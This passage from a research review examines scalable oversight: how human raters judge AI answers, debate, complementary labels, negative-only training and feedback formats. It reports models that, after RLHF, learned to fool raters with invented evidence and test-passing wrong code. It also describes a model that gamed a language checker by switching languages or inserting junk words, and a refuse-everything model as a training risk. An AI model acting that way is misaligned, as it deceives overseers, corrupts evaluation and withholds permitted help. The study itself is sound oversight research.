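Berger and colleagues also calculated how often a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, would side with it in a disagreement. These people agreed with 71% of the AI's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same as that of people who received advice. They rejected far fewer wrong answers mainly because they agreed with the AI more often.

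In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested different kinds of help for lay raters judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict agreed with 86% of its right verdicts, compared with 71% for raters without help. But they also agreed with significantly more of its wrong verdicts, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

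Raters who saw only the web pages and quotations that the fact-checker had found agreed with more of its right verdicts, but not with more of its wrong ones.

| | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | 82% | 63% | 0.6 |
| Berger and colleagues, people who received advice they disagreed with | 34% | 20% | 0.4 |
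| Berger and colleagues, second person who had not seen the advice | 71% | 53% | 0.5 |
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 71% | 39% | 0.9 |
| Jain and colleagues, web evidence only | 79% | 36% | 1.2 |

(The d′ values are rough, because they come from pooled averages.)

When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had practised more, showing them the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence reduced it.

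Offering people an alternative answer doesn't necessarily help them notice mistakes either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed lay people GPT-5-mini's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the top answer was right but by only 5 when it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. People tended to choose the top answer even when the second was right.

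Expertise may help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When an AI system suggested the wrong label without explaining it, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%.

Agreement between AI systems can make their mistakes more persuasive. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), when teams answering questions with AI help started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. The rate was above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

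All of these rates depend on the answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that people reading medical images appeared to follow the AI's mistakes in 15.6% of cases. The figure fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist standard and left out ambiguous images. So some of the apparent mistakes were probably disagreements about borderline cases.

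### Training that removes the visible errors

Training a model on raters' judgments may make the errors they can find rarer than the ones they miss. Suppose raters notice the flaws in half of a model's wrong answers. If the model learns from their ratings to avoid only those flaws, the raters will catch none of its remaining wrong answers, even though they are as skilled as before.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters accepted more of the models' wrong outputs after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training hardly made the models more accurate. For answers about stories, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one training method and from 47% to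 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

Raters usually checked programs by running a few simple tests. Before the model's training, wrong programs typically failed the first test, but afterwards some passed every test the rater wrote. The programs also became harder to read, and the arguments about stories used more convincing made-up evidence. Raters put at least as much effort into checking answers written after training as those written before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

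However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the training. The model being trained saw so little of each story that it could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The model that scored its answers did not see the story at all, so it could reward persuasive arguments but not correct ones.

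When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of Wen and colleagues' three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training, but they still show that raters can miss many errors when a model has learned to sound convincing.

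### Models that point out errors

One response is to train AI models as critics, so that raters only have to judge whether a reported flaw is real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. Raters who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, including some in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

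But a critic can also report flaws that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They helped mainly by rejecting some of its claims that code was wrong.

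This is useful, but Jain and colleagues point out that the team of people and critic found no more errors than the critic could find alone. Refuting an answer is also not always easier for AI critics than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could solve the same problems.

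### Hearing both sides

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They could also see which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story, so they did not have to rely entirely on the arguments.

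In such experiments, researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is a demanding test of a judge's resistance to persuasion, but a judge who accepted an ordinary AI system's answers would usually be right much more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that argued for its own answer.

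Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but with weaker AI models instead of people as judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage. Judges were more accurate with debate when the stronger model preferred the wrong answer, but less accurate when it preferred the right one. This suggests that part of debate's effect was to make judges less likely to agree with the model.

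Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment included a short version of debate, in which half the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants moved less than the others towards the answer GPT-3.5 had given when asked directly. They were more accurate when that answer was wrong and not noticeably less accurate when it was right, but the overall gain in accuracy (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant.

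In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the fact-checker argue for both verdicts did no better or worse than raters without help, whether its original verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments. Both experiments gave people only one round of arguments, so neither shows how well judges could do if the debaters answered each other's points.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

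Debate relies on the honest side being able to point to a mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and colleagues, who tested debates between people, described a way this can fail, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that the honest debater cannot say where the mistake is, despite knowing that the argument must be wrong.

An opponent can know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. Mersenne's claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime can illustrate this. If the number is not prime, it has a prime factor below its square root, which is about 12 billion. A debater could divide the numbers below that square root into 1,000 equal ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Once Lucas had proved that the number is not prime, an honest opponent would have known that at least one of the 1,000 claims was false, but nobody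 could have said which until Cole found the factors.

The false claim is the one about the 16th range, which contains 193,707,721. A judge who fully checked one range at random would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

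In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is cannot reliably improve on those estimates, so the estimator can express doubt about the conclusion without finding the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent.

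The main assumption is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The argument about 2⁶⁷ − 1 violates this assumption. If all 1,000 claims are certain, the number is prime, but if each has a 99.9% chance of being true, at least one could easily be false. A prover with a true conclusion therefore needs an argument that satisfies the assumption, and there may not always be one. The result is also a theorem about AI debaters, so it doesn't show how accurately people would judge the claims at the end.

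### Checking 722 manuscripts

Mathematics favours raters, because a single bad step refutes a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). A reader can recognise a wrong plus or minus sign in a proof without being able to write the proof.

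The three withdrawals reveal little about how many of the other 719 manuscripts were correct. Checking a difficult proof can take weeks, so the lack of a refutation after one day was weak evidence that a paper was correct, much like a failed search for errors by one of Recchia and colleagues' participants.

The Xena Project, which promotes proofs that a computer can check, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with such proofs. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so it would reject a proof in which a sign error broke a step. Readers still have to check that the statement Lean has verified is the one the paper claims to prove, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. For these papers, a computer can confirm that the proof is correct, whereas human readers alone could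 only report that they had found no errors. The other 400 or so manuscripts still needed someone to look for flaws.

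## Can "this is wrong" stand in for the right answer when AI is tested or trained?

Some questions are too broad for any one person to check an AI system's answer. The cause of a patient's symptoms might lie in the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the blood, and few doctors are expert in all four. But a cardiologist who can't name the disease may still be able to rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Ren Yin, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama use such judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI system is right without an answer key.

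### Estimating accuracy from rejections

In their scheme, each option on a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, a computer picks one specialist at random, who says only whether the answer lies in their field, so each reply is either an ordinary label (yes) or a complementary one (no). The AI system answers the same questions separately.

Suppose specialists have rejected one option on each of 100 four-option questions, and the model answers 70 of the questions correctly. If the specialists make no mistakes, the model's right answers never match a rejected option. On the other 30 questions, the model has picked one of three wrong options, and the rejected option is equally likely to be any of them. The model therefore picks the rejected option on about ten questions and avoids it on about 90.

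The estimate runs this reasoning backwards. Each match exposes a mistake, and with four options there are about three mistakes for every one exposed. For K options, let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the rejected option. Then:

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2) / (K − 1)

Solving for A gives:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With K = 4 and q = 0.90, A is 2.70 − 2 = 0.70.

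The method depends on choosing the specialist at random. Crowd workers who could choose which class to rule out tended to pick obviously wrong ones. A reasonably good model rarely gives those as answers, so it would look almost perfect. Asking people to reject the most tempting wrong option would make the model look worse than it is.

Rejections are also less informative than right answers, so the estimate needs more of them. To be as precise as an estimate from n_o ordinary labels, it needs this many complementary ones:

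n_c = (1 + (K − 2) / A) × n_o

For a model that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, estimating accuracy with the same precision takes about 3.9 times as many rejections as ordinary labels. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points with 300 ordinary labels and 5.2 points with 300 rejections, so matching the ordinary labels would take about 1,160 rejections. With ten options, the ratio would be more than 12.

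Using the specialists' yeses as well as their noes considerably reduces the number of answers needed to match an ordinary label. If 400 specialists' answers include 100 yeses and 300 noes, the best combination of the two is as precise as about 178 ordinary labels, or 2.2 answers per ordinary label instead of 3.9. Although the scheme is designed around elimination, the yeses provide more than half of the information while making up only a quarter of the answers.

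### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tried the estimate on two small OpenAI models, using benchmarks with known answers. The table shows averages over three runs and the typical standard error of a single run.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy by the full answer key | Estimate from ordinary labels | Estimate from the same number of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
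| MedQA (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 |

(Each estimate uses 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA.)

The accuracy estimated from rejections was about right on average, but any single estimate could be far off, especially with ten options. Combining ordinary labels with a larger number of rejections gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

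Two other tests used options that resemble specialists' fields. In one, the model had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese company's financial report came from. Its estimated accuracy was 10.8% from rejections alone and 19.4% from ordinary labels, but the first estimate had a standard error of about 16 points. With so many options and such a weak model, about 70 times as many rejections as ordinary labels are needed, according to the formula. The method did better on medical abstracts, where the two estimates were 68.8% and 70.4%.

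The researchers also used rejections to improve AI systems. They ran two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, in which an AI model proposes workflows (sequences of steps for answering a question), tests them and builds on the ones that score well. They replaced the usual score, accuracy against an answer key, with either q (the share of questions on which a workflow avoided the rejected option) or the accuracy estimated from q. On GPQA, MATH and the medical abstracts, the resulting workflows beat well-known ones designed by people.

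This result shows that rejections can guide a search, but it doesn't show how much better the search would have done with right answers. The choice of score also seemed to matter more than it should. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% when guided by q but 42.4% when guided by the estimated accuracy, even though the estimate always rises with q and so both scores rank any given set of workflows the same way. Some of the gap may come from how ADAS uses the size of the scores, and some from luck, since only 88 questions guided the search. The main results use whichever score did better, which may slightly overstate how well the method works.

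No specialist took part in any of these experiments. A program looked up the right answer to each question and generated rejections from the remaining options, so every rejection was correct. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics, but they don't test whether people's rejections are reliable.

### What a few mistaken rejections do

Suppose 4% of rejections hit the right answer, which is close to the error rate of crowd workers labelling photographs. Suppose also that these mistakes are unrelated to whether the model is right. The model with 70% accuracy avoids the rejected option 90% of the time when the rejection is correct. When the rejection is mistaken, the model avoids the rejected option only if its own answer is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. Then:

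q = 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.876

The estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.876 − 2 = 0.628, so a 4% error rate makes a model that is right 70% of the time look about 63% accurate.

In general, if a share e of rejections is mistaken, the estimate for a model with accuracy A on questions with K options falls by e(KA − 1). The drop is largest for accurate models on questions with many options. With ten options and the same 4% of mistakes, a model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only 58% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

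If e is known, a simple correction recovers the true accuracy:

A = (estimate − e) / (1 − eK)

But measuring e requires questions with known answers, and the method is meant for cases where those are scarce. The correction also fails if people and the model tend to get the same questions wrong. For the model with 70% accuracy, the estimate would be 74% if all the mistaken rejections fell on questions the model also got wrong, and 58% if they all fell on questions it got right.

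In this scheme, a specialist who wrongly rejects an option has failed to recognise a right answer. A cardiologist's "no" rules out every heart disease, including those that look like indigestion, so its reliability depends on the cardiologist's ability to say yes when the cause is the heart. If there are four options, and specialists miss one in eight of the answers that lie in their own field but never claim an answer that doesn't, 4% of their noes will be wrong.

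Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they point to methods for handling such labels. They also suggest that the approach could extend beyond exam questions. For example, when a large computer service fails, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the fault lies elsewhere. But if the fault comes from how two components interact, every engineer might truthfully report that their own component works.

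### How a penalty moves probability

Developers can also use rejections to train a model directly. A language model assigns each possible answer a score, and its probability of giving that answer is proportional to e raised to the score. Training raises some scores and lowers others.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that only penalises wrong answers. If the model gives a wrong answer that had probability p, that answer's score falls by p(1 − p), and every other answer's score rises by p times its own probability. (Both changes are multiplied by a step size, which is 1 in the examples here.) Of these other answers, the ones the model already favours therefore gain the most.

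Suppose a question has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and only X is right. The table shows how penalizing answer Y once affects two different models.

| | X (right) | Y (wrong) | Z (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with some knowledge, before | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| The same model, after | 38% | 50% | 11% |
| Model with almost none, before | 0.1% | 60% | 39.9% |
| The same model, after | 0.1% | 48% | 52% |

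The first model improves without anyone telling it the right answer. When Y loses probability in the second model, nearly all of it moves to Z, and when training penalises Z, it moves back to Y. It would take roughly a thousand such penalties to make X the most likely answer.

An ordinary label works much faster for the second model. The usual way to train a model on a right answer raises that answer's score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other answer's score by that other answer's own probability. With the same step size, this takes X from 0.1% to more than 50% in five steps. If the model never produces a right answer, even a standard method that uses both rewards and penalties doesn't help. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a result by Youssef Mroueh that a question with zero probability of success stays at zero.

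### Penalising only the wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models made eight attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training only penalised wrong attempts, a method the researchers call negative sample reinforcement, while another only rewarded correct ones.

The table gives results for one of the models on new problems from the same collection. The last column counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts was right.

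| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Penalties alone did almost as well as the standard method on the first attempt. They kept the model's answers varied, while rewards alone made the model repeat solutions it had already found. On a smaller, harder set of competition problems, penalties alone were slightly worse than rewards alone on the first attempt (10.0% against 11.6%) but better over 256 attempts (53.3% against 43.3%).

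Penalizing wrong answers and rewarding right ones would be identical if training could consider every possible answer, so a "wrong" doesn't inherently carry more information than a "right". Probabilities add up to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right answers by the same amount. The methods differ because training sees only a few attempts. Rewarding the right ones makes those solutions more likely at the expense of other right solutions that the model didn't try.

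The experiment also didn't test how well people eliminate wrong answers. A program marked attempts right or wrong by comparing them with a known right answer, and it was about equally reliable for both.

The result also depends on how much the model already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that penalties alone worked on mathematics, where the Qwen model was already strong, but rewards alone did better on logic tasks, where it was weak. We would expect this from the three-answer example. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that using only one kind of example harms reasoning, and that penalties alone succeed only with certain models. Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall when they continued with penalties alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they kept some reward for right answers.

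### Which wrong answers are worth rejecting?

Correctly rejecting an answer can make a model worse. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, penalising an answer the model rarely gives has little effect, because that answer's probability, p, is small. Simpler methods, which push down the probability of bad answers on a fixed list, lack this safeguard. They lower the penalised answer's score by 1 − p and raise every other answer's score by the probability of that other answer.

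Suppose such a method penalises Z in the model that gives the right answer, X, a probability of 30%, and the wrong answers, Y and Z, 60% and 10%. The penalty lowers Z's probability to 3%, but it also raises Y's to 71% and lowers X's to 26%.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the penalised answer becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a very simple classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. According to *SPS* (2026), it also occurs in reinforcement learning and makes a model's answers less varied.

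The answers that are easiest to reject are often ones that a good model would rarely give, which is a problem for a plan to collect easy rejections from people. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains models on wrong answers with plausible reasoning for this reason, and cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. But near misses are also the errors that people are most likely to overlook.

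### Training on what people rejected

*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) started with about 14,000 pairs of responses from a safety dataset in which people had marked one response in each pair as preferred. Some of the preferred responses were harmful, since a response can be better than the other one and still be bad. So the researchers discarded the preferred responses and trained only on the rejected ones, a method they call distributional dispreference optimization.

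The method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score from 1.36 to −4.27 (lower is better). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on preferred and rejected responses together, lowered it only to −1.02 with the same pairs and −3.16 with the full dataset, which had about 23 times as many human labels. The first method didn't change the model's score on a general knowledge test, but it lowered its helpfulness score somewhat.

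However, the improvement also depended on training the model to favour responses it had written itself, many of them after instructions to behave morally. Without those instructions, the harmfulness score was 1.09, so about 95% of the improvement disappeared. Training the model only to avoid the rejected responses left the score at 1.21. The human labels were all negative, but the method still needed examples of what to do instead. In a test on another model, better examples of good responses made little difference to harmfulness but a large difference to helpfulness.

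Duan and colleagues argue that people identify bad responses more readily than good ones. They cite psychological research on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones, but this bias doesn't show that people judge bad things more accurately. Their data can't test this either, because the responses came in pairs, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. A rejected response could be harmless, just as a preferred one could be harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse how often the negative labels were wrong.

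*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The researchers made most of these labels by splitting existing pairs, calling the preferred response good and the other bad. Many of the original judgements came from people, though one dataset contained AI feedback. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and it still beat DPO on one model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

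That is weaker evidence than it seems that the model learns mostly from the bad examples. To make up for the imbalance, the researchers gave each remaining good example about 13 times the weight of a bad one, so the good examples still had a third more weight in total. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones. They suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, although the reverse may hold for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

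### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) proposes a general theory of why negative feedback works, drawing on Popper, Taleb, and Gartmeier and colleagues, but reports no new experiments. Cheng argues that "which response is better?" has no stable answer that a model could learn. The answer depends on who is asking and why, and on accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities that affect one another. A comparison reduces all of this to a single choice, so a model trained on comparisons picks up superficial signs of quality, such as agreeing with the user (sycophancy).

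According to Cheng, asking what is wrong with a response differs from asking which response is better, because errors are discrete, people can check each one independently, and a factual error remains an error in every context. People could therefore, in principle, list them all. On this account, each prohibition permanently rules out some responses, so once there are enough prohibitions, almost any response that remains should be acceptable. Preferences don't accumulate in this way, because two comparisons made in different contexts can contradict each other.

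Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may be impossible to define by prohibitions. Cheng therefore proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and keeping preferences for the rest.

The argument is plausible for some rules. A reader can often see that a response reveals someone's home address without judging how good the response is overall. But even a short list of prohibitions can rule out an unlimited number of errors. One of Cheng's examples is "do not contradict established facts". Checking that a response obeys this rule means checking that every claim in it is true, which is a confirmation judgement.

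Prohibitions can also conflict and depend on context. A doctor should not disclose one patient's records or withhold information that another patient needs. If the two patients are sisters and one has an inherited disease, the doctor may be unable to obey both rules.

Removing errors also doesn't necessarily leave something acceptable. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every question breaks none of the prohibitions in Cheng's main example. A developer could prohibit needless refusals, but that amounts to asking for a helpful answer. This is a real risk in training, so the method described in *Honesty Is a Race* includes a penalty for false rejections to keep the model from rejecting everything.

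The probability left on wrong answers also matters. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard question 0.1% of the time, and training removes 99% of the probability on wrong answers. If the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities, the right one rises to only about 9%.

The experiments Cheng cites by Zhu, Duan, Ethayarajh and their colleagues support the theory less well than Cheng suggests. Zhu's team used an exact automatic check, Duan's needed good examples as well as bad ones, and Ethayarajh's gave good examples more total weight. KTO, the method Ethayarajh's team tested, weights good and bad examples equally by default, although Cheng describes it as giving extra weight to losses.

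Another of Cheng's examples is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own responses using a written list of principles. Cheng attributes its success to principles that are mainly prohibitions. *C3AI* (2025) compared positively and negatively worded principles on five sets of human preferences and found that the positive ones matched people's decisions better. This counts against Cheng's explanation, but not decisively, because Cheng's complaint is that people's preferences are a poor guide.

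Asking people what is wrong probably would not remove the biases in their preferences either. The journal reviewers in Mahoney's experiment judged the same procedure more harshly when they disliked the results. Raters could also find fault with answers that contradict their beliefs, and a model trained on those complaints could learn to give answers that match the raters' beliefs.

### Errors that nobody penalises

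Models sometimes find ways around a rejection. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker marked every answer in English as wrong, even if the mathematics was right. One model learned to answer in Chinese. Another kept using English but inserted repetitive words that stopped the language-identification program from recognizing it as English. Both then improved at the task, so the mistaken rejections only delayed their progress. But when a checker rejects everything in a subject, the model has no useful signal to learn from and cannot improve there.

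Errors that a checker accepts may do more harm than right answers that it rejects. *Honesty Is a Race* cites evidence that systematic false acceptances can make training collapse in ways that the average error rate doesn't predict. Training only on rejections doesn't solve this. Suppose a model gives the right answer, X, 30% of the time, and two wrong answers, Y and Z, 30% and 40% of the time. Raters always notice the flaw in Y but never the one in Z. Each penalty for Y raises Z's score more than X's, because Z is already more likely. The model's preference for Z over X therefore grows with each penalty, even though every rejection is correct.

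## How should feedback be collected when raters know less than the system?

Raters can't report a flaw they don't see, but the form they fill in affects how much of their knowledge reaches the developer. A rater who suspects that an answer about tax is wrong might reject it, prefer another answer, or write that the second paragraph uses last year's threshold. An accountant checking the answer could locate the suspected error only from the written comment.

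| Format | What the rater reports | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether one answer is right | Strict and lenient raters differ even if they know the same things |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two answers is better | Both may be wrong |
| Ranking | The order of several answers | Raters have to order answers they can't tell apart |
| Striking out | Which answers are wrong | Raters strike out the obvious ones |
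| Marking the first wrong step or passage | Where an answer goes wrong | Raters often disagree about the place |
| "Cannot tell" | That the rater can't judge | Overuse hides what raters do know |

### Comparing and ranking

Comparing two answers avoids the problem of strictness, because the rater doesn't need to decide what is good enough. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested this on aesthetic judgements. When people scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, some gave extreme scores to 10% of them and others to 81%. When they compared pairs, each person's ranking matched the group's slightly better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 instead of 0.71 to 0.87. Developers commonly train on comparisons rather than scores, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

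People don't always repeat their own preferences, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

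A full ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, but a rater who can recognise only the worst answer has grounds for just three and must guess the rest. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that developers need far fewer comparisons if they pair answers with similar win records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, instead of pairing them at random. However, this tends to match answers of similar quality, which a rater with limited knowledge may be least able to judge.

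### Naming the error

When raters name the error behind a rejection, someone else can check whether it is real. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and raters reject half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Only 50 of their 140 rejections are correct. If the raters name an error each time, an expert can check only the 140 passages they identify. An expert who confirms 90% of the real errors and 10% of the imaginary ones will uphold 54 rejections, of which 45 (83%) are correct. The expert won't catch the 50 wrong answers that the raters missed.

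For answers with numbered steps, raters usually read in order and stop at the first wrong step, since later steps may depend on it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used this method with raters who had no expertise in the subject, and at least three of them checked each solution.

Raters agree much more on whether a solution contains an error than on where it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators check 18 AI-written solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time about the final answer and 86% of the time about whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat approaches that a solution tried and then abandoned. The researchers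 decided to count these as errors only if they included a false claim.

Asking raters to name errors also gives them a way to settle disagreements. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems and explained the error. Annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons, then accepted or rebutted them, for up to two rounds. The researchers discarded about 15% of solutions along the way and kept 3,595. All three annotators agreed on 76% of those, and two of the three agreed on the rest.

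Careful checking takes a lot of time and money. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), faculty and graduate students took about six minutes per response just to label whether it contained an error. Labeling for *MathDebugger* (2025), which also included finding the earliest error in wrong answers, took 30 graduate students, ten reviewers, two months and about $50,000.

In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators who marked a step as wrong had to correct it before the AI system could continue. This requirement produces a complete solution, but it excludes raters who can see that a step is wrong without knowing what should replace it. When raters know less than the system, the correction should be optional.

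People can also invent an error to justify a rejection. Yeadon and colleagues found something similar in AI checkers when they gave them sound solutions along with a false answer labelled as known to be correct. The checkers reported errors 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the additional cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. Anyone checking a named error should therefore examine it before seeing the supposed right answer.

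Checking each step can also make people too suspicious. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that this checking could help on hard tasks where an AI system's advice was misleading, but that people who made mistakes in the intermediate steps sometimes relied too little on good advice.

### Marking passages

Essays and summaries have no numbered steps, so raters can highlight passages instead. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in pairs of long AI answers, gave reasons, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, probably because careful reading takes most of the time either way.

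Annotators marked about nine disliked passages for every liked one. They agreed moderately about which answer was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark. They didn't have to mark every flaw, so two people who highlighted different passages might have accepted each other's criticisms, and a developer can't assume that annotators approved of the passages they left unmarked.

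An AI model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained a small model to prefer each new version to the one before. When people compared the small model's answers with those of other models, it earned an Elo rating of 1634. A model trained on the plain choices scored 1465. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor beats another, and this gap implies that the first model would win about 73% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. The experiment also tested highlighting and rewriting together, so it can't show how much highlighting helps on its own.

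Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues compared four feedback formats in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*. Each of 136 people used one format to review up to 100 descriptions of short video clips in 30 minutes. Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by selecting the wrong words. Correcting the words and writing free text took much longer. Free text was the most informative at first, but by the last quarter of the session its quality had fallen below that of selecting or correcting words.

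The researchers then used the feedback to train two AI models to judge whether a description matched its clip.

| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

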